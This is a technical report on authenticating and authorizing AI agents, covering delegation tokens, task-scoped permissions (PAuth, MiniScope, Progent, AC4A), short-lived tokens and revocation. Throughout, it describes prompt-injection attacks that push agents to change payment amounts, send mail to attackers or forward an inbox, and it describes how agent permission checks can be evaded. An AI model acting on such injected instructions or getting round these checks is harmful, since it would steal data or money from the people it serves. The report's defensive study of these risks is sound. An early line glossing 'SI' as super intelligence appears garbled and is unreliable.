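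NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still open for comments in mid-November. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's current term for AI.) NCCoE had released a summary of the responses. The page described a demonstration as only one possible outcome, while the conference listing describes it as planned. Either way, companies don't yet have a tested NIST design to copy.

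The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used sign-in standards, has a community group on identity management for AI. The group's threat-modelling subgroup wrote the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) in March. The foundation's work now also draws on AAuth, a proposal by Dick Hardt, the editor of the 2012 OAuth standard, as Flanagan (2026) reports in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*

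The IETF's main effort is AIMS (AI Identity Management System). An early version, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026), applies existing standards to agents instead of defining new protocols. It requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, which may be a SPIFFE name, and calls static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity", according to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*.

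The headline by SecureW2, which sells certificate software, overstates the draft's status. In September, SecureW2's *What Is IETF AIMS?* described it as an individual draft that the IETF had not endorsed. Flanagan reports that by December the draft had moved to the IETF's working group on workload identity, but it was still not a standard.

Flanagan also describes a second proposal called AAuth, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, which would extend OAuth and is unrelated to Hardt's. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), a draft by McGuinness, addresses a smaller but more immediate problem. McGuinness points out that no specification defines a consistent way to use the "act" entry across different kinds of token, or to indicate what kind of actor it describes. Until one does, a finance system from one vendor may not be able to interpret how another vendor's identity service labels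 an agent.

### More accounts to steal and manage

Critics object that separate identities add more accounts when companies already manage accounts badly. If 200 clerks each have three agents, and each agent has its own account in the finance system, email and shared files, the company gains 1,800 accounts that somebody has to create, review and close. Auth0 argues for separate identities but also lists "credential sprawl" among the problems of current systems. Veza's count of accounts without an owner suggests that many of the 1,800 would eventually be forgotten.

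Supporters reply that the agents have access either way. An agent without its own account uses the clerk's, so anyone who takes over the agent can do everything the clerk can. With workload identity, the agent's identity is a directory entry rather than a secret a thief could steal, and its credentials can expire within minutes. Delegation can also reduce the number of identities. One invoice agent can serve all 200 clerks, using tokens that name the clerk it is working for, so the company manages one identity for that job instead of 200. The company can also withdraw the agent's authority to act for one clerk without affecting the others.

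This arrangement makes the service that issues the tokens a much more attractive target. Auth0's Token Vault stores long-lived refresh tokens centrally and gives the agent only short-lived access tokens. The company then has fewer places to guard, and an attacker who takes over the agent gets little. But an attacker who breaks into the vault could get tokens for many users and systems, as the Drift attacker did at Salesloft.

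The objection is therefore strong against giving every agent a service account with a permanent API key. It is much weaker against delegation with short-lived tokens, as long as the company protects the service that issues them well and removes agents it no longer uses.

### What a browser agent can use

An agent inside the clerk's browser session can only impersonate the clerk. The finance system created the session cookie for the clerk, and the agent's vendor can't add an "act" entry to it. A workload certificate for the extension wouldn't help either, because the finance system's website doesn't request one. NIST describes the same problem with agents that run under a user's account on a local computer, where they impersonate the user and have broad access.

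Software like BeyondTrust's may be able to tell the agent's actions from the clerk's on the clerk's machine, but the finance system would still record both under the clerk's name and apply only the clerk's limits.

The company could instead create a "clerk-assistant" account with read-only access to the northern region's invoices, and the clerk could sign the browser agent in to it in a separate browser profile. The agent would then act under its own account, and the finance system would refuse any cancellation it attempted. This may require an extra licence, and it works only if the clerk never signs in to their ordinary account in that profile.

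ChatGPT's cloud browser comes closer to delegation because it signs its requests. A finance system that checked the signature as well as the cookie could log both the software and the employee, and refuse payments initiated by the software. But the finance system's maker would have to build that rule, and the signature contains nothing about the task.

The agent could also use the finance system's API with a delegated token, and use the browser only for sites without an API. A supplier's old portal might offer neither an API nor a second login, in which case the agent can work there only through the clerk's login.

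## Limiting permission to the task

A delegated credential can limit an agent to the permissions for one task, but someone first has to work out what those permissions are. The clerk asks for a list of three overdue invoices without specifying any permissions, and the available scopes are too broad for the task. "invoices.read" covers far more than three invoices, and a typical scope for sending mail lets the agent write to anyone.

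### Operators and operations

Sharma and colleagues describe this gap as the difference between an operator and an operation. "Transfer" is an operator, while "Transfer $100 to Bob" is an operation because it includes the operands, the values the operator works on. An OAuth scope permits an operator, so a user who wants an agent to pay Bob $100 must either grant it the whole transfer permission or give up on the task. The bank never learns what amount and recipient the user intended, or that there should be no second transfer.

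Narrower scopes don't solve this. A bank that offered a separate scope for each combination of 400 suppliers and 20 payment ranges would need 8,000 scopes, or 24,000 if there were three accounts to pay from. A scope for payments up to $500 would still let the agent pay $499 when the user said $100. Some values also aren't known when the user grants permission, such as the amount in a request to pay a quarter of a bank balance.

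According to Surapani and colleagues, a system can control which tools an agent sees, whether it may use a tool in the current step, what arguments it may pass, how much data it gets back, and what authority a helper agent receives. Many products limit only which tools the agent sees. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that the frameworks control which tools an agent has but don't by default authorize each call. Without that check, an agent with a mail tool can send a company's invoice list to any address.

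### Rich Authorization Requests

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, extends OAuth to handle requests that need more detail than a scope can hold. It defines a field in which an application describes exactly what it wants to do. Its main example is a payment of 123.50 euros to "Merchant A", including the merchant's account number. The authorization server uses these details to ask for the user's consent, and the server and the payment service enforce them together.

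A request to read one invoice could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "invoice_access",
  "locations": ["https://finance.example.com"],
  "actions": ["read"],
  "identifier": "1042"
}
```

The authorization server must reject any type or field it doesn't recognise, which prevents it from silently ignoring a limit. The application still has to write the request carefully, because every action in an entry applies to every kind of data in it. If an entry lists "read" and "write" for "contacts" and "photos", the application gets all four combinations. An application that only needs to read contacts and change photos has to send two entries.

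Each system defines what its own fields mean. Permission to write includes permission to read in some systems but not in others, so there is no standard way to tell which of two requests is broader. That makes it harder to enforce the rule that an agent may pass on only authority it has. The authorization server needs separate comparison logic for each type of request.

Sharma and colleagues object that the application must know every value when it makes the request. The clerk's agent doesn't know which three invoices are overdue until it has searched for them. It could make a new request after the search, but in a longer task the user would have to approve almost every call. Rich Authorization Requests therefore suit a single payment to a known supplier better than a task whose details the agent discovers as it works.

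### How PAuth checks a call against the task

Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization). The user approves the text of a task once, and each server determines which calls follow from that text. In their example, the user asks to pay a quarter of the user's balance at Citi from an account at Chase.

1. The user reviews the task and submits it with a signature, so the agent can't change the wording. Both banks receive the text.
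2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model has no access to web pages or other outside data that might contain an injection, and Chase never runs the program.
3. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that determines the transfer. The result is a symbolic description of the call Chase should receive, which Sharma and colleagues call a natural-language slice:

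```
Chase.transfer(USER_ID, CITI_ID, Citi.getBalance(USER_ID)/4)
```

4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in an envelope, a small record that pairs the value with the expression that produced it, `Citi.getBalance(USER_ID)`. Citi signs the envelope.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $100 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, puts 400 into its own expression, gets 100 and accepts the call.

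A transfer of $101 doesn't match, and neither does a transfer of $100 to anyone else. In both cases, Chase doesn't accept the task alone as permission and asks the user about that specific payment. The envelope is necessary because Chase can't look up a balance at Citi. Without the envelope, a misled agent could say that the balance was $4,000 and pay $1,000.

The slice can also include conditions. In another version of the task, the user wants to pay only if the balance is over $1,000, so Chase checks that condition against the signed balance before it calculates the payment.

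Some values can't be predicted from the task. If the user asks the agent to email the third address in a file, the mail server puts a placeholder in its slice that no real address can match, so the user gets a question. The agent can avoid this by looking up the address first and adding it to the task, highlighted for the user to check. The clerk's errand would probably run into the same problem, because a mail server could predict a plain list of customers, amounts and dates, but not a covering note that the model writes in its own words.

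### What AuthBench tested

Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark called AuthBench on top of AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for agent security. AuthBench has 100 harmless tasks in banking, workplace chat, office work, travel and shopping, and 634 adversarial calls that change an amount or recipient, use a tool the task doesn't need, or skip a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls.

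The researchers got the perfect score on harmless tasks after rewriting some of them to include missing details. With the original wording, PAuth accepted 71 of the 100 without asking the user anything. One original task was to check and update next month's rent, and the revised version added that the rent should be $1,200. Asking the user was right when the amount was missing, but real users often write requests like the original.

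The 634 blocked calls are also less informative than they seem. Once Chase has the right slice, the check is simple arithmetic and comparison, and it gives the same answer every time. The language model's translation is the uncertain step. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no mistakes. But the tasks weren't a random sample of what people ask agents to do, and even if they had been, zero errors in 100 would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The main tests used GPT-4.1, and newer models probably translate better.

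Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors are usually safe because PAuth blocks anything the slice doesn't permit. That holds for a garbled account number, which would just cause an extra question, but less well for an omission. If the model dropped the condition that the balance must be over $1,000, Chase would accept a payment the user had ruled out.

### What PAuth takes for granted

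PAuth assumes that the task is unambiguous. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, because OAuth gives an agent too much permission even when the request is clear. They suggest that the agent restate its interpretation for the user to confirm. Surapani and colleagues are more wary, pointing out that dividing a task into slices can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may produce a request for a broader slice than the user intended.

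The user must also review every task carefully before submitting it. A clerk who pastes a customer's email into the request could sign an instruction the customer had hidden in it, and PAuth would then enforce that instruction.

Each server needs a language model that can interpret the task. This adds a small cost for every server involved, between $0.002 and $0.038 per task in the tests. Persuading the maker of the finance system to add PAuth is likely to be harder. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a company could instead run a trusted intermediary that checks each call and then makes an ordinary OAuth request. The guarantee would then depend on that intermediary, which holds the tokens.

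PAuth also shows the task's text to every server involved. Chase learns that the payment is a quarter of the Citi balance, and the envelope contains the balance itself. A company might not want a supplier's portal to read a task that also mentions the supplier's competitors.

### Roles and permissions chosen for a plan

Most companies already use roles, which need no new technology. But the company has to trust the administrator who writes them, and even a narrow role such as "overdue-invoice reader" has to cover every task of that kind. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, a September 2026 paper, argues that companies no longer have to accept these limits for agents, because an agent's task arrives as text and software can choose the permissions when it assigns the work.

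In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes keeping the agent's role as an upper limit on its permissions. Within that limit, a classifier selects the permissions the current task needs, and company policy prohibits certain combinations. An agent can't misuse a credential it never received, regardless of how it reasons. But if the classifier wrongly includes permission to send payments, the agent has that permission for the task.

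*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that calculates permissions from the agent's plan instead. The system first reads a service's documentation to find which calls each OAuth scope allows. The agent submits a list of the calls it intends to make, and a solver finds the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers them. By default, a scope's weight is the number of different calls it allows.

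Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a worse result. Suppose the agent needs to read an invoice and a customer record. One scope covers the invoice and allows five kinds of call, another covers the customer record and allows six, and a third covers both and allows seven. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives a total of 5 + 6 = 11, whereas the solver would choose the third scope, for a total of 7. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, more than one scope permits 24 of the 37 calls.

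The example also shows a weakness of the default cost. If one of those seven calls deletes invoices, the third scope still ranks best, even though the other two might allow only reading. Zhu and colleagues say developers can use a different cost, but someone then has to decide how many reads are as bad as one deletion.

MiniScope made tasks take 1–6% longer. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes, the commercial models found the best set in 70–83% of cases and the open models in 20–34%. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best models available. However, *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models still left out permissions the work needed and granted unused or sensitive ones.

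The solver also found excessive permissions in six connectors that ChatGPT and Claude used in 2025. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission for 50 kinds of call when its tools needed 32. It could modify and delete email, although its interface described it as read-only.

MiniScope treats the service's documentation and the user, who approves any new scope, as trusted and the agent as untrusted. However, it doesn't restrict what the agent does within a permitted scope. If the plan includes sending an email to the controller, a misled agent can send that email to someone else, because doing so uses the same call and the same scope.

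### Rules on calls and on resources

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent's tool calls with rules that cover arguments as well as tools. A rule can let the agent send a Slack message only to "alice" or read only the latest 20 emails, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver then checks whether each change would allow any new calls. Progent automatically applies changes that wouldn't, and someone has to approve the rest.

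Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. Shi and colleagues got these results with a setting that automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes there were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider.

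Progent depends on sensible initial rules, the person who approves expansions, and accurate tool descriptions. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Progent also can't yet handle agents that click on a screen, such as the clerk's browser agent.

Sharma and colleagues classify Progent as a system of fixed rules written in advance, but its current version generates new rules for each task. Progent could limit a payment to $100 after the agent reads a $400 balance, but unlike PAuth, it has no signature from Citi to prove where the $400 figure came from.

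*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources rather than to tools. An application arranges its data in a hierarchy, such as year, month and day for a calendar, and supplies a function that maps each call to the resources it touches. An agent with permission to read June 2026 can't read July or add an event in June. The same permission applies whether the agent calls the calendar's programming interface or opens its web page. On the web page, AC4A covers forbidden parts with dark boxes before the agent sees them.

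Sharma and Grossman tried this on Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent could search for flights freely, but it needed the user's permission to book flight DL 1847 and then another permission to read the credit card. These demonstrations show that the design works on real pages, but Sharma and Grossman didn't measure how often it fails.

AC4A can only be as accurate as the application's mapping. If the function lists only January for a call that also reads data from February, an agent with permission for January alone can make the call. On web pages, anything without a mapping stays visible, including fields left out by mistake. The researchers wrote a mapping for Outlook without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. AC4A also has no simple way to allow a purchase only if it costs less than $200.

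| Approach | What sets the limit | Reported result | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | An administrator's decision about a kind of work | In use at most companies, but covers more than one task | The administrator |
| MiniScope | The calls in the agent's plan | 1–6% more time; six connectors with excessive permissions found | The scope documentation and the user |
| Progent | Rules a model writes from the task, checked by a solver | Successful attacks down from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% | The first rules, the approver and the tool descriptions |
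| AC4A | Permissions on parts of an application's data | Worked in demonstrations; no success rate | The application's mapping and whoever grants permission |
| PAuth | The signed text of the task | 100 clear tasks accepted, 634 adversarial calls blocked | A clear task, a careful user and the servers' translation |

These results don't rank the systems, because each one measures something different. Even when systems take the same test, counting only successful attacks and finished tasks can miss excess permission. *Ajar* (2026) measures how many necessary and unnecessary calls a defence would allow, giving more weight to unnecessary calls that are harmful. Among five defences tested on AgentDojo, two allowed almost the same share of unnecessary calls but differed by 37 percentage points in harmless tasks completed. One of the strictest defences also refused the most necessary calls. A company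 that compared only how much each defence blocked could choose one that refuses so many necessary calls that its clerks soon switch it off.

### Least privilege begins with the plan

An agent may choose an unnecessarily intrusive plan, so a system that grants only the access the plan needs can still grant too much. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) therefore argues that least privilege begins with the choice of plan.

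For the clerk's task, the agent could filter the invoices inside the finance system and read three rows. It could also get the same three names by exporting the whole ledger and uploading it to an outside analysis service. The second plan requires permission to export the ledger and disclose it to another company. If MiniScope received only that plan, it would calculate the smallest set of scopes for that plan and might ask the clerk to approve far more access than the task requires.

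Let g be the goal, q the lowest acceptable quality, and Π_q(g) the set of plans that reach the goal at that quality. A(π) stands for the permissions that plan π needs, and G for the permissions the agent currently has. The agent should look for a plan

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

The agent should choose a plan that does the job well enough and needs only its current permissions. If those permissions, G, cover searching for overdue invoices, reading their basic details and writing to the controller, the filter satisfies the condition but the upload doesn't. If no plan satisfies it, the agent can ask for a specific extra permission, offer a less complete result or ask the user to clarify the task.

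When several plans satisfy the condition, it may still be unclear which one uses the least authority. One plan might read sensitive records on the company's own computers, while another sends less sensitive records to an outside service. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so the company has to decide which exposure it considers worse. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its solver's best answer is unique, and that the ToolPrivBench benchmark excludes cases in which it was unclear which tool had more privilege. Scores on that benchmark are therefore weak evidence about the hardest choices.

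Zhou and Zhang's paper is a survey, and it doesn't include a test of a planner that follows their rule. An agent also can't compare plans it hasn't generated. Still, Zhou and Zhang identify a limit of any system that starts from a finished plan.

### Limits that disappear on the way to the credential

Even when the agent chooses a good plan and the user approves exactly the right limit, that limit may never reach the system that should enforce it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The policy correctly records the summary and the recipient, but the software that issues the credential grants a general permission to send mail. When the agent sends the summary to Bob, the mail service finds the credential valid and delivers the message.

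Every component has followed its own rules. Zhou and Zhang express the missing requirement as

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. ℰ gives every effect that M(P) allows, α describes those effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The condition requires that the system allow nothing beyond what the policy permits, though it may allow less. The condition fails here because the system allows delivery to Bob, which the policy does not permit.

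The mail service could fix this by checking the recipient itself, for example against a Rich Authorization Request. If it accepts only a general permission, another program has to intercept the agent's calls and block the message to Bob. MiniScope does this by keeping the real credentials away from the agent and checking each call before passing it on. But anyone who steals the credentials from such a program can bypass its checks, just as the Drift attacker could use tokens taken from a vendor without going through the vendor's agent.

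Tools can also change after approval. If an invoice tool starts sending its data to an outside service for analysis, its name and arguments may stay the same, so every existing rule would still allow it. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool an "effect contract", a description of the data it reads, where it sends that data and what it changes. A new version with different effects would then need another check. A contract that omits the new disclosure wouldn't trigger that check, so someone has to verify the contracts too.

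### Permissions that are harmless until combined

Checking calls one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for authorized calls whose combined effect goes beyond what anyone meant to allow. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) lists ten dangerous combinations of capabilities. For example, an attacker could steal data through an agent that can both read files and send data over the network, or install a backdoor through one that can both write files and start programs.

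The clerk's errand is close to the first of these, because the agent has to read company records and send a message. Banning that combination would stop the errand as well as the theft, while a rule that the agent may message only the controller would stop just the theft.

Reviewing combinations of permissions by hand quickly becomes impractical, because an agent with 20 permissions has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. The permissions in a combination may also belong to different agents, such as one that reads the ledger and another that publishes the company newsletter. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing these combinations across a company before the agents run, so that administrators can add approvals or redesign the permissions where the risk is greatest.

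Quantities can add up in the same way. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and passes the job to two helpers, each with permission to buy one. The company gets two items even though both helpers obey their limits. To prevent this, the helpers need a shared record in which the first to act reserves the purchase before making it. The same record helps after a timeout, when the first order may have gone through even though the agent received no confirmation.

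### Permissions the agent acquires during the task

Some tasks give an agent access that didn't exist when the user approved the task. An agent that registers with a supplier's portal may receive an account and an API key, and an agent that rents a computer may receive the permissions that come with it.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that allows an agent to spend $20 on one isolated computer with read-only access. The price is right, the order is valid and the provider delivers, but the computer comes with an administrator credential and can reach outside networks. The purchase still passes every check, because the checks cover the payment and not what the agent can do with the computer.

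The design quarantines a new resource so the agent can't use it. A separate program queries the provider to find out what the resource can actually do, and a monitor compares the result with the task's limits. The monitor also accounts for everything the agent already holds, so it can enforce a rule that an agent may read sensitive data or publish externally but not both. If the resource passes, the agent receives a handle that works only through the monitor's software, and it never receives the provider's credential.

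A spending limit can't replace this check. Four free accounts cost nothing but may give the agent four extra workers, and a refund returns the money without necessarily cancelling the credential. In tests on five kinds of resource, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang wrote those sequences in advance, so the results mainly confirm that the software follows its rules. The design needs truthful information from the provider and control over every route by which the agent could use the resource. A key that a portal displays on a web page in the clerk's browser would already be outside that control.

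### Granting permission in stages

Critics of task-scoped permission, such as Ibrahim and Li, consider it infeasible to list an agent's operations in advance. Ibrahim and Li would instead limit which resources the agent can reach, based on the company's existing access rules, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. The 29 AuthBench tasks that PAuth couldn't fully authorize as originally worded support the objection, since even short requests often leave out a value the agent has to discover.

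A system can instead grant permission in stages. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, already recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*. For the clerk's errand, the agent might first get permission to search for overdue invoices and see only their numbers. If it finds three, it then gets permission to read the customer, amount and date on those invoices and to send one message to the controller.

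Shi and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. Progent first allows the agent only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so Progent proposes permission to read mail and post on Slack, which someone approves. When the agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice", Progent automatically limits posting to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Forwarding it would require a new permission to send email, which the approver can refuse.

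The solver's output can show the approver that both requests would expand the agent's permissions, but not that one is legitimate and the other is an attack. Both came from text in an email. Zhou and Zhang propose separating them by deciding in advance what each source may influence. A company directory may supply the controller's address because the clerk has already named the controller as the recipient. A note in an invoice may supply an amount but can't add a recipient. A user can also let a manager's task list direct the agent within a fixed set of actions, so Alice's email could lead to a Slack post but never to a payment.

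When access is granted in stages, each expansion may interrupt someone. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, Zhu and colleagues found that MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. The agent also needs some access before it can explore, and a first stage that lets it search every invoice already exposes a lot of data.

Limiting permission to the task is hardest when the task is an investigation. If the controller asks an agent to find out why the March accounts don't balance, nobody knows in advance which records it will have to open. But the controller can still rule out payments, changes to suppliers and messages outside the company. The agent can start with read access to the March ledger and, if the error comes from a February invoice, request access to the February ledger.

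## Limiting permission in time

An agent with a narrow permission, such as permission to read three overdue invoices, can still use it next year unless it expires or someone revokes it. With just-in-time access, the permission expires automatically soon after the task.

### A ten-minute grant

Suppose the company's invoice agent has an identity of its own, and the clerk asks it to send the controller the three overdue invoices. A just-in-time grant could work like this:

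1. At its baseline, the agent can prove which program it is, but it can't read invoices or send mail.
2. The clerk starts the task. The agent asks the authorization server for permission to search for overdue invoices, read three of them and send one message to the controller. The request names the clerk and the task.
3. A policy service checks that the clerk has these rights, that the company lets the agent use them and that the task is still open.
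4. The authorization server issues one token for the finance system and one for the mail system. Each lasts ten minutes.
5. The agent attaches a token to each call, and the receiving system checks the token's signature, expiry time and limits.
6. The tokens expire, and the agent is back at its baseline.

Each token contains its own expiry time, so nobody has to remember to revoke access. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry becomes permanent in practice.

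In the second step, the agent needs a credential before it can ask for one. Surapani and colleagues would give it a starting credential that proves only which program is asking. If that credential also let the agent read invoices, the agent would have the standing access that the grant is supposed to replace. They also note that no widely adopted vocabulary describes an approved task in a form the receiving system can enforce, so the finance system may be able to enforce "read" and "ten minutes" but not "for the overdue-invoice task".

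Zero standing privilege is the policy that no identity keeps privileged permissions between tasks. It limits when an identity may act, whereas least privilege limits what it may do. A role that can only read overdue invoices may satisfy least privilege even if the permission stays in place all night, unused. Under zero standing privilege, an agent that reads those invoices for ten minutes on each of 250 working days would hold the permission for about 42 hours a year instead of 8,760.

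Vendors differ on how much standing access an agent should have. *Zero Standing Privileges*, a guide from Permit.io, which sells authorization software, recommends none. Microsoft recommends a minimal baseline role with temporary additions. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* recommends zero standing privilege only "where feasible", because every system the agent touches has to accept short-lived credentials, which an old supplier portal that offers only permanent accounts can't do.

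Permit.io's guide includes a sample token for an agent that compares invoices with purchase orders. The token lasts ten minutes, names two invoices and allows at most 50 records. But the grant behind it lasts 90 minutes, so the agent could presumably renew the token eight times. The guide warns that silent renewal can turn temporary access back into standing access.

### Two calls a second

Many default token lifetimes date from a time when a person operated the software. According to Microsoft, access tokens from Entra, its identity service, last one hour by default but can last up to 28 hours in sessions that support revocation signals. Tokens for Azure DevOps, its developer service, generally last an hour too.

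Compare a clerk who opens a record every 20 seconds with an agent that makes two calls a second:

| Token lifetime | Clerk's calls | Agent's calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 | 120 |
| 10 minutes | 30 | 1,200 |
| 1 hour | 180 | 7,200 |
| 28 hours | 5,040 | 201,600 |

An agent that uses a programming interface can easily make two calls a second, but a browser agent that waits for a screenshot after every click is much slower.

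Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates the exposure after a revocation by multiplying the agent's call rate by the token's lifetime. An agent that makes 120 calls a minute with a ten-minute token has an exposure of 1,200 calls. Cutting the lifetime to one minute reduces the exposure to 120 calls, but if a new version of the agent works ten times as fast, it returns to 1,200.

A call budget limits how many calls an agent can make, however fast it works. The overdue-invoice errand needs about five calls, so a budget of ten leaves room for a few retries. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for agent permissions, the signed token contains both an expiry time and an initial call budget. A gateway in front of the company's systems counts the calls and refuses any more once the budget is used up.

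Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, uses budgets slightly differently. The agent gets a new credential after each block of calls, unless someone has revoked its permission. In a simulation, an agent made 100 calls per time step after a revocation. A token lasting 60 steps let it make 6,000 calls, while a budget of 50 calls let it make only 50. These results follow directly from the formulas, so the simulation mostly confirms the arithmetic. In another scenario, where ten slower agents passed work to each other, the budget did no better than expiry. It allowed 32 unauthorized calls on average, compared with 30 for expiry.

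An agent with a smaller budget has to renew its permission with the issuer more often. Parakhin estimates that a budget of 50 calls adds a renewal to 2% of calls, and a budget of 10 adds one to 10%.

A budget on the number of calls does not limit the harm each call can do, and Parakhin notes that an attacker could choose the most damaging calls the budget allows. The attacker in the Drift thefts requested up to 10,000 support cases in one query, which a budget of ten calls would have permitted. The budget therefore has to limit the number of records too, as Permit.io's sample token does.

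### Single-use grants and key-bound tokens

A grant for a payment would naturally be limited to one use. A single-use grant covers one exact operation, and the receiving system has to carry out that operation and mark the grant as used together. If the finance system pays first and marks the grant a moment later, a second request could arrive in between and also be paid.

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built a version of time-limited permission for cases where one service approves a change and another makes it. The approval service issues a reservation containing the exact change, the version of the record, an expiry time and a random single-use identifier. The second service makes the change and uses up the reservation in one indivisible step. This added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took 47–57 milliseconds.

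Budgets and expiry times both still apply to a thief who has copied the token, but they leave the thief something to use. Binding the token to a cryptographic key can make the copy useless. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a standard way to do this:

1. The agent's software creates a pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. When it asks for a token, it signs a short proof with the private key. The authorization server ties the token to the matching public key.
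3. For every call, the software signs a new proof. It contains the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The finance system checks that the proof matches both the call and the key.

A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign the next proof without the agent's key. But malicious code running inside the agent's software may be able to use the key where it is, which Fett and colleagues consider beyond what DPoP can prevent. The code could also sign proofs dated in the future and send them to the thief. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a value it has just issued. The proof doesn't cover the contents of the request, so the same proof would be valid whether a message was addressed to the controller or to a stranger.

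### Taking a permission back early

If the clerk cancels the task after two minutes, the ten-minute tokens may keep working for the other eight. Many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, without contacting the authorization server that issued it, so they still accept the agent's token after that server revokes the permission.

*Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on the security company ERNW's Insinuator blog, reports that revoking a user's refresh tokens prevents renewals, but an ordinary access token can remain usable for up to 90 minutes. An agent making two calls a second could make 10,800 calls in that time.

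The finance system could instead check the token with the issuer at every call, which takes extra time. Or the issuer could give every token a very short lifetime. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests about five minutes, so that an agent discovers a revocation when its next renewal fails. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks".

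Services can avoid both the constant queries and the wait by sending each other signals. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines standard messages for this, including ones for a revoked session, a changed entry in a token and a new risk level. The profile (CAEP) covers "human or robotic users". The OpenID Foundation has approved it as a final specification, according to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*.

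When an administrator revokes the invoice agent's session, the identity service notifies the finance system, which rejects the agent's next call even though the token hasn't expired. The agent's software then has to return to the identity service, which checks all the conditions again.

Microsoft's documentation says its version may take up to 15 minutes to cut off access. In ERNW's outside measurements, SharePoint and Teams usually cut off access within 10–40 seconds, while Exchange, the mail system, often took up to five minutes. These figures are rough because ERNW took only three measurements for each combination of service and event. An agent making two calls a second could make 80 calls in 40 seconds and 600 in five minutes.

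Limited coverage is a bigger problem than speed. Of the 740 Microsoft resources whose tokens ERNW could inspect, 33 supported the signals. Other companies can't connect their own systems to Microsoft's implementation through a public interface, so a finance system from another maker may keep accepting a token until it expires. An application also chooses for each request whether to ask for a token that responds to signals, so a thief with a stolen refresh token can ask for one that doesn't, unless the company has bound the refresh token to a device.

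Microsoft justifies its 28-hour tokens by arguing that signals, not expiry, end access when something goes wrong. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. With support this patchy, the caution seems right, although ERNW found the longer lifetime at only seven of the 33 resources.

A company that grants just-in-time access by adding the agent to a group for ten minutes should also account for the time membership changes take to reach other services. Microsoft says this can take up to a day for services such as Exchange and SharePoint. The company's directory could show the agent back at its baseline permissions while the mail system still accepts its calls.

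### What revocation can't undo

Zhou and Zhang argue that the effect of revocation depends on how far an operation has gone. For the clerk's errand, the stages look like this:

| When the clerk cancels | What revoking the permission does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent reads the invoices | Blocks the reads | Nothing |
| After it reads them | Blocks further reads | The amounts are in the agent's conversation, and other software may have copied them |
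| After the mail system accepts the message | Blocks further messages | The mail system may still deliver this one |
| After the controller receives it | Blocks further messages | The controller has the list |

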